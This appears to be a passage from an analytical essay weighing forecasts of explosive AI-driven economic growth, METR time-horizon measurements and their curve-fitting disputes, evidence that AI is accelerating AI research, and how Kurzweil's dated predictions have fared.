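Luis Garicano and Alex Imas examined whether this holds for AI research, where the conditions for self-sustaining progress are easiest to meet. According to the economics writer Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, they found that AI progress had sped up but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. Their model suggested that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find too.

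### Gordon and the great inventions

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, goes further than Bloom and his co-authors. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the inventions that changed daily life the most arrived between about 1870 and 1970, and that most of them could happen only once. Electric light, running water, cars and antibiotics changed how people ate, travelled, worked and survived. Computers greatly changed communication and entertainment, but changed most other things much less. By his estimates, total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970. In the best decade since then, 1994 to 2004, it grew by about 1 per cent a year.

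The Australian economist John Quiggin gave an example of this unevenness in his 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*. His copy took six weeks to arrive from the United States by surface mail, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship.

Infant mortality strengthens the argument, but it also shows how much depends on the measure. In *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, deBoer notes that in 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1970 the figure was about 20, and now it is a little under 6. Deaths per thousand births fell by about 80 in the first seventy years and by about 14 since, but the death rate halved about every 30 years in both periods. Progress therefore did not slow in percentage terms, though the earlier change made a greater difference to parents.

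Technologists often reply that the statistics miss much of what computers do. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, said that nobody had a good way to measure what was happening in Silicon Valley. A free map or video call does add little to GDP. Nordhaus agreed that official figures understate growth in some sectors, and designed test 6 to see how much growth this could hide. If better computers let a hospital treat more patients, but statisticians fail to record the improvement in the computers, the hospital's recorded inputs stay the same and the gain appears as higher productivity in health care. He found no broad gain of this kind outside information technology.

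The unmeasured gains would also have to be huge. If productivity had grown by 3 per cent a year for twenty years while the statistics recorded 1 per cent, the American economy would now be almost half as large again as measured, a difference of over $40,000 per person each year. Older figures also missed a lot, since GDP never captured the full value of saving children's lives with clean water.

A better reply is that large gains take time. In *AI anxiety*, the policy writer James Pethokoukis points out that manufacturers needed decades to redesign their factories around electricity, and that fewer than one in five American businesses used AI in early 2026. Spending on software, training and new procedures can lower measured productivity before raising it, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Computers followed this path, with a productivity boom that came a quarter of a century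 after the first microprocessor and faded within about ten years. A similar boom from AI would be welcome, but it would be nothing like a singularity.

### Explosive growth

FAI's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* explains that economists discussing AI usually use "explosive growth" to mean about 30 per cent a year, which would double the world economy every two to three years. Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, at the other extreme, expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Pethokoukis's *AI's phony war?* gives this estimate alongside forecasts from the US Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, which both expect growth below 2 per cent for the next decade.

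Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for explosive growth on the loop in which growth pays for more AI workers, how fast the AI workforce could expand, and the burst of output that would come from automating many tasks within a few years. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and concluded that none decisively rules explosive growth out. This is a modest conclusion, because explosive growth could still be unlikely.

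In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu adds that farming and industry each brought an acceleration of roughly this order, and that poorer countries have often grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. Neither precedent is very close. The earlier accelerations multiplied the world's growth rate many times, but from such a low base that together they added only a few percentage points. Countries catching up can copy methods already developed elsewhere.

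Ben Moll and Alex Imas, both economists, accept the theory and doubt the timetable. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, show that an ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion once machines replace workers, because extra capital no longer runs into a shortage of labour. Even so, they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4 to 5 per cent a much more reasonable baseline. Five assumptions would all have to hold for double-digit growth:

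1. AI automates work quickly and in every part of the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. Cyber incidents caused by AI don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

If the five assumptions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 3 per cent, but they are not independent. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) begins with a passage claiming that automated AI engineers would solve "all the remaining bottlenecks" to automating everything else. If that is right, the first assumption would hold if the fifth did. The fifth also matters a great deal for timing, since the economy in Nordhaus's simulation needed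 about 70 years to take off with steady innovation.

Moll and Imas also advise people to think about levels before growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 per cent a year. One that grows by 16.6 per cent a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, which would make the economy four to eight times as large in 15 years. The arithmetic is useful, but because of exponential growth bias, asking about levels may produce forecasts that are too low as easily as it corrects forecasts that are too high.

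They have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their main claim is wrong, because growth of 12 per cent would fall below that limit but still refute the claim.

### Weak links

Most economists expect problems with the second assumption. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because people still want buildings and an essay is a poor substitute for one.

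The same reasoning applies to research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, shows that growth can stay steady, with capital's share of income well below 100 per cent, even when machines do nearly everything. It also shows that a few steps in research that are hard to automate can prevent explosive growth, even after AI has automated the others.

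How long some steps resist automation therefore matters more than how fast AI improves at the rest. As in parallel computing, if a tenth of the essential work stays at human speed, output can rise at most tenfold. If only a hundredth does, the limit is a hundredfold. In Nordhaus's example, output per pilot doubles when an airline goes from two pilots per aircraft to one, and becomes infinite when it goes from one to none.

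Charles Jones uses this to argue for a middle position. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he notes that American output per person has grown by a steady 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. He expects weak links to delay any acceleration, perhaps for decades. If AI eventually removes nearly all of them, he thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. Jones joined Anthropic at the end of June 2026, but he had finished the article before the company approached him.

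Some sceptics make the bottleneck argument too quickly. The Korea Times article says that manufacturing, law and banking make up about a fifth of the American and British economies, so that doubling their productivity would raise total output by "only 20 percent". Spread over ten years, that would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the present American rate.

### The demand for computation

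Quiggin had made a similar argument about demand two decades earlier, in his review of Kurzweil. When he read the debate over Moll and Imas's essay, he realised that the review contained the relevant analysis, and he reprinted it in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*.

The original, *Singularity draft review* (2005), describes two futures equally compatible with Moore's law. In one, computers do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth falls to zero. In the other, digital methods take over one activity after another, as they already had with photography and music, and each activity then improves at the speed of computing. Quiggin thought that a few years of growth at 70 per cent, the rate he gave for digital communications after 1990, would make most economic forecasts irrelevant.

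The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, or how much more of it people buy as the price falls. If the elasticity is 1.5, each halving of the price leads people to buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 per cent more, so after ten halvings they spend 32 times as much. If it is 0.5, ten halvings reduce their spending to a thirty-second of its original level. Only an elasticity very close to 1 keeps computing's share of the economy steady, which is why Quiggin calls the situation a knife-edge.

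He thought the actual figure in 2005 was slightly above 1, and suggested why it might stay near there. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes several times as much computing as the last. If every doubling of computation brings the same benefit, customers will double their use whenever the price halves, so their spending will stay the same. Many uses of AI may work this way, since the computing needed for each gain in quality tends to grow exponentially.

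By November 2026 he was applying the argument to AI companies. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) he observed that the price of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, was falling steeply while demand grew fast, and asked whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it slightly more likely that AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others alone, in which case investors would lose most of their money, but he added that nobody could be sure. A past elasticity is a poor guide because it reflects the uses that computers had at the time. Demand could jump if AI learned to do work that people already pay a lot for.

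Hanson doubts that excellence in mathematics and coding will lead there. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), he compares AI to a country that trains everyone in mathematics and then tries to live by selling mathematical advice, for which the world has little demand. He also argues that programmers' total pay should have risen noticeably if AI had made them much more productive, and that it hasn't. That test doesn't work if AI mainly replaces programmers, because their total pay could then stay flat or fall while software output rose rapidly.

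## Measurements of AI progress

Economic statistics reflect a new technology only after firms have bought it and learned to use it, whereas tests of AI systems show changes within weeks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It expresses an AI system's ability as the time a person would take to do the same work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

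### How METR derives a time horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. Each AI system then attempts every task about six times. Systems fail more often at longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. If t is the length of a task and h is the system's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

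p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.6, a system with a horizon of ten hours should succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is one hour.

A ten-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a human, not how long the AI works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are for newcomers, such as a freelance programmer seeing the code for the first time. Someone who knew the project would need less time. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks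 of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original set of 170 tasks with a set of 228 and measured several models on both.

| Model | Released | Horizon, original tasks | Horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
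| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |

METR first estimated the 50 per cent time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that discourages steep curves. For a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length, so an error in this penalty affects the strongest models most. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The table's figures for Opus 4.5 and earlier models predate the correction.

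By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, few failures remain from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

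The speed of growth depends on where one starts counting.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A doubling time that shortens with later starting dates is consistent with a steadily rising growth rate, as in Kurzweil's double exponential. It is also consistent with a single jump in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason step by step before answering. The measured growth also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Since 2024, horizons have grown tenfold a year on the original tasks and seventeenfold on the new ones, for largely the same models.

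On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that gives a horizon of about a working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months. These second-hand figures show neither a slowdown nor a further drop in the doubling time, since 3.6 months is about 110 days.

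### The case for levelling off

Three researchers at the Wharton School and the University of Pennsylvania doubt that the growth was exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

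Their logistic fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes against 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had chosen its exponential to minimise error in the logarithm of the horizon, and which curve fits better depends largely on whether error is measured in minutes or logarithms.

Suppose a curve puts GPT-4's horizon at 10 minutes instead of 5.4, and that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the latest model in the data, at 190 minutes instead of 173. The curve is off by nearly a factor of two for GPT-4 and by only a tenth for the newer model. But the newer model's error counts about 14 times as much if the fit uses squared errors in minutes, while GPT-4's counts over 40 times as much if it uses squared errors in logarithms. Data from before 2024 therefore have almost no effect on a fit in raw minutes. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about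 two seconds, and a curve that put it at a full minute would be wrong thirtyfold but add almost nothing to the total squared error.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on a handful of recent models. From February to November 2025, the record on METR's original tasks rose from 56 minutes to 94, 109, 138 and 173. This increase is almost linear, at about 13 minutes a month. A logistic curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the fit places the midpoint in this period. But the same five numbers also correspond to a doubling every 165 days, faster than the trend since 2019.

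Measuring error in logarithms is better here than measuring it in minutes, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon. GPT-4's interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes and GPT-5's from 68 to 281 minutes, and both span about a factor of two either way. Minimising error in minutes gives most of the weight to the measurements with the largest errors.

The logistic curve can also be tested against later models, because its ceiling is twice its value at the midpoint. METR's figures on either side of the June 2025 midpoint were 94 and 109 minutes, so the curve passes through roughly 100 minutes there and levels off near 200. Claude Opus 4.5's estimate of 289 minutes on the same tasks was already above that ceiling. METR published it in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues' data stopped one model earlier. Opus 4.5 alone could not refute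 the curve, because its interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes included the ceiling.

METR measured later models only on the new tasks, which raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent. Raising the logistic curve's ceiling by the same percentage gives about 310 minutes. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is slightly above that, and Mythos Preview's 16 hours is three times as high, so a logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025 is no longer tenable.

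### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which splits ability into two technologies. One is the base model, trained on large amounts of text, and the other is the reasoning that developers later trained into it. If b stands for the base, r for reasoning, and γ1 and γ2 are constants, the horizon is

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Both b and r follow logistic curves. When quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add, so their product can keep looking exponential, as in Kurzweil's succession of paradigms. But Ge and colleagues say that another technology is not guaranteed to arrive, and that growth ends if none does.

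They also prove a theorem about a simplified case, in which several logistic curves of equal steepness follow one another at regular intervals. The product of these curves grows fast at first, more slowly as each one flattens, and stops growing after the last has flattened. In METR's data, by contrast, growth sped up after 2023. The fitted model can accommodate this because its reasoning component has its own steepness.

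In the fitted model, the base passed its midpoint on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from 173 minutes gives nearly six hours for June 2026. The remaining growth in reasoning could at most double that, so the model levels off at around 12 hours if the base has little left to contribute. On the newer tasks, it might level off at 18 hours.

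Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by the spring, when this curve should have been at nine hours or less on the new tasks. GPT-6 Astra's figure of a working week would be about twice the ceiling. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence against the forecast, but weaker than the evidence against the single logistic, because the ceiling is a rough calculation and Astra's figure comes from a third set of tasks.

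The preprint is more cautious than its critics sometimes suggest. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are. They admit that they tested every model on the data used to fit it, that their two-part model has more adjustable numbers than METR's exponential, and that comparing errors in minutes is an unfair test of a curve fitted in logarithms. They also acknowledge that nobody has validated the assumption that the base and reasoning parts multiply. The version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, has the same aim but a much bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

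METR objects that nobody can reliably estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early part. For the same reason, METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling a few doublings above the present level.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered the Wharton paper in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but argues that this doesn't show when it will happen. He shows that the next model released after the analysis landed well above the predicted curve, and puts the paper first in a list of S-curves that people announced too early. The list also includes United Nations projections that falling birth rates would level off and forecasts that solar power was about to stop growing.

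These examples show that the mistake is common, but Alexander chose them because they were mistakes. Someone could also list exponentials that people extended too far, such as airliner speeds and von Foerster's population curve. Alexander himself says that the airspeed record rose through a series of technologies and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour.

When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander recommends using Lindy's law, the rule that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If an observer arrives at a random moment in a trend's life, the chance that the trend ends within a further time t is t/(T + t), where T is its current age. Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. It therefore has a 2/9, or 22 per cent, chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

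The answer depends on which trend one means. The faster growth that began in 2024 was about two years old when Alexander wrote, and the same formula gives it an even chance of ending within another two years. If it did, horizons might go back to doubling every seven months, which would still be exponential growth. Alexander is right, though, that anyone who expects AI to level off before a particular point should explain what will stop it there.

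### The problem of scale

The dispute so far has been about the shape of a curve measured in minutes. The same progress looks almost linear on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, o1 (December 2024) at 142.3, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. Scores rose by about 9 points a year up to o1 and 14 a year afterwards. Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024, and growth was fairly steady before and after it.

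The two measures are compatible. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. If E is the index, and h0 and E0 are the horizon and score of some reference model, the rule is

h = h0·2^((E − E0)/5)

An index that gains 15 points a year can correspond to a time horizon that doubles every four months. The index grows linearly and the horizon exponentially, but both measure the same models, and one is a transformation of the other. One could equally define a measure that grows faster than exponentially, such as 2 raised to the power of the horizon in hours.

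Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is improving exponentially without an interval scale, on which every unit represents the same amount of change. Degrees Celsius are such a scale for temperature, but no measure of AI ability is one. Tests can usually show which of two models is better, though a rise in score from 80 to 90 per cent could reflect a small advance or a huge one.

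Human working time is measured in equal units, but a task that takes a person twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty for AI. In this analysis, difficulty barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily with each further doubling of human time. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

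This could explain some of the rapid growth after 2023, because the best models of early 2024 had horizons of about four minutes, just below the easy stretch. It can't explain all of it, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already passed that stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of an hour, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours less than a year later. Between those two models, horizons doubled about every hundred days on the harder part of the scale.

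A claim of exponential growth is therefore about a quantity in a particular unit, and it matters when the unit matters. Kurzweil's claim about computing meets this condition because people can count operations and dollars. The horizon partly meets it, because an employer who pays by the hour saves twice as much when a machine completes a task twice as long, even if the task isn't twice as hard. Exponential growth in intelligence itself has no definite meaning without a unit.

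Predicted dates are less of a problem because people can check them without settling what kind of growth occurred. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, roughly two doublings beyond a working week. If the doubling time of 3.6 months holds, models would reach a one-month horizon in the spring of 2027. A sudden change of pace is also fairly robust, since a sharp bend in one measure remains a bend in any smooth transformation of it, although its size can change.

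According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*, OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity during pretraining, the stage at which they learn to predict text, and proposed using the figure to track the pace of AI. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step. It involves no human tasks, has a fixed mathematical meaning and doesn't need harder questions as models improve, but it is hard to tell from perplexity what a model can do.

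### What the progress costs

The inputs to AI training are measured in standard units and have grown exponentially. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020, and the cost of the largest training runs about 2.4-fold a year from 2016.

Cunningham and his colleagues put the gain at seven index points for each tripling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a fivefold yearly increase in compute should add about ten points a year, and a yearly tripling of efficiency another seven. The total of 17 is not far above the 14 that Epoch AI has observed. On these figures, each extra point requires about 17 per cent more effective computing power than the last, so the index rises steadily only because compute and efficiency grow exponentially.

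If training compute stopped growing and efficiency kept tripling, the index would gain seven points a year and horizons would double about every eight or nine months. Progress would probably be slower than that, because researchers need computers for the experiments that produce better algorithms. If the cost of training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, the successor to a run that cost $100 million in 2023 will cost about $100 billion by 2031. The trend therefore depends on continued investment, as Moore's law depended on a growing number of engineers.

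One source of growth, the expansion of reinforcement learning, may already be close to its limit. This method trains reasoning models by having them attempt problems and strengthening whatever led to correct answers. Developers at first used very little computing power for it, so they could increase the amount many times over at little cost. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of all computing. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR reportedly found in November, so the slowdown had not arrived by then.

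### Real work in the laboratories

Computers can check the answers to METR's tasks and to the problems used in reinforcement learning, so models may be improving fastest at what METR measures. In earlier work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged their output as a whole. For its November update, METR tried tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

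Internal data from AI companies show a similar trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

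Naam focuses on reliability. He estimates an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from Google's data. Extrapolating METR's trend with capability indices gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected some gap, because its tasks suit newcomers while a company's researchers know their own code. Naam puts that expected gap at tenfold at most.

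A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would lag its performance on METR's tasks by only about a year and a half if it improved equally fast on both. Naam accepts that exponential growth soon makes up for such differences. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. He had read OpenAI's first figures, which ended in July, as showing no growth.

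OpenAI's published success rates can be read as evidence of fast or slow progress, depending on the success threshold. Fitting a METR-style curve to the rates at the two task lengths gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable at short ones. These figures are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. The tasks may also have become harder, since researchers are likely to give harder work to agents they trust more, which would lower the measured success rate.

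### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. If a machine instantly did a quarter of a project's successive steps, the project would go only a third faster. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

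Two months later METR came close to finding one. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI but called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

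In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, saying that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if accurate, they would be compatible with METR's estimate, because making a little under half of a process 12 times faster makes the whole about 1.7 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and their median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If they are right, the agents make the remaining staff about 1.7 times as productive.

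Naam and METR disagree more about what caused the acceleration than about whether it happened. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals, and cites Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who say that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR, which saw internal data, found that AI was the main cause. It accepts that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change, and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. The factor of 1.9 also depends on the assumption that a point on the index means the same at every level, which Lewis disputes.

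The result depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of LessWrong posts, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits quite well.

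Outsiders can't choose between these readings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also question how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

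A doubled pace would make the line on the index steeper, but it would lead to Good's intelligence explosion only if the speed-up itself kept growing. Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up was at least 1.5 in September and 1.7 a few weeks later, and METR then arrived at 1.9. Part of that rise came from adding newer internal models to the data. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

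## How dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil has been publishing predictions for decades ahead since 1990, and enough of his dates have passed to check them.

### Kurzweil's scores

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in the late 1990s, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. Of 147 predictions, he rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The "essentially correct" ones were late, but he expected them to come true within a year or two. He counted them as correct when he claimed a score of 86 per cent.

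Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, split the same predictions into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the website Youtopia, also rated them. Years later, 34 volunteers rated 105 statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

| Who scored | Year predicted | Statements | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
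|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The rest were partly correct or impossible to decide. The 12 late predictions explain little of the gap, since Kurzweil would still have scored 78 per cent without them. Most of the gap comes from how generously he interpreted his own predictions.

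For example, he rated as essentially correct his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. To reach a dozen, he counted the printer on a person's desk and noted that a single processor may soon contain eight "computers". He gave the same rating to his prediction that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. The example he gave of a machine already in use was the Raven-B, a surveillance drone with a wingspan of 4.5 feet, and the bird-sized machines he listed were still in development.

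John Rennie objected in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that such loose readings leave very little to predict. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010. If that meant only that smartphones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it had already happened when he said it.

The scores also depend on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions in early 2010 and 147 by October. One of Armstrong's volunteers cited a passage predicting that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that ordinary roads would still carry most local traffic. The volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed prediction about new roads scored 50 per cent. The volunteers could also be wrong about the facts. One commenter suggested they might not know how widespread the latest products were,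 and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see whether they changed their ratings.

Luu (2022), in *futurist predictions*, gave Kurzweil a much lower score of 7 per cent. Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that one of Kurzweil's admirers had cited in support of the 86 per cent figure. By the same method, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent, mainly by betting against other people's rash claims.

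A percentage therefore means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30 per cent was far better than chance, but several readers asked how anyone could calculate the score expected by chance. On his blog, Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compared the records of science-fiction writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and he found no clear benchmark for a good score either. According to *dan luu on futurist predictions*, Karnofsky rated Kurzweil between "fine" and "mediocre". That seems fair for the ten-year predictions, but the twenty-year ones did clearly worse. The 2045 date is a forty-year prediction, made in 2005.

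### Hardware, software, medicine and society

Kurzweil predicted that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 million billion calculations a second. The actual record that year was about 1.8 million billion, roughly an eleventh of his figure. IBM's Sequoia reached the predicted speed in 2012, less than three years late. Kurzweil said he was off by a few years, while a critic describing the same miss called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong".

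He did worse at predicting what form hardware would take. He expected computers in rings and earrings by 2009. By 2019 he expected chips made of carbon nanotubes, phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images, and an artificial sense of touch surrounding the whole body. Five of his 2019 predictions were judged false by every volunteer who rated them, and all five concerned virtual reality or simulated touch.

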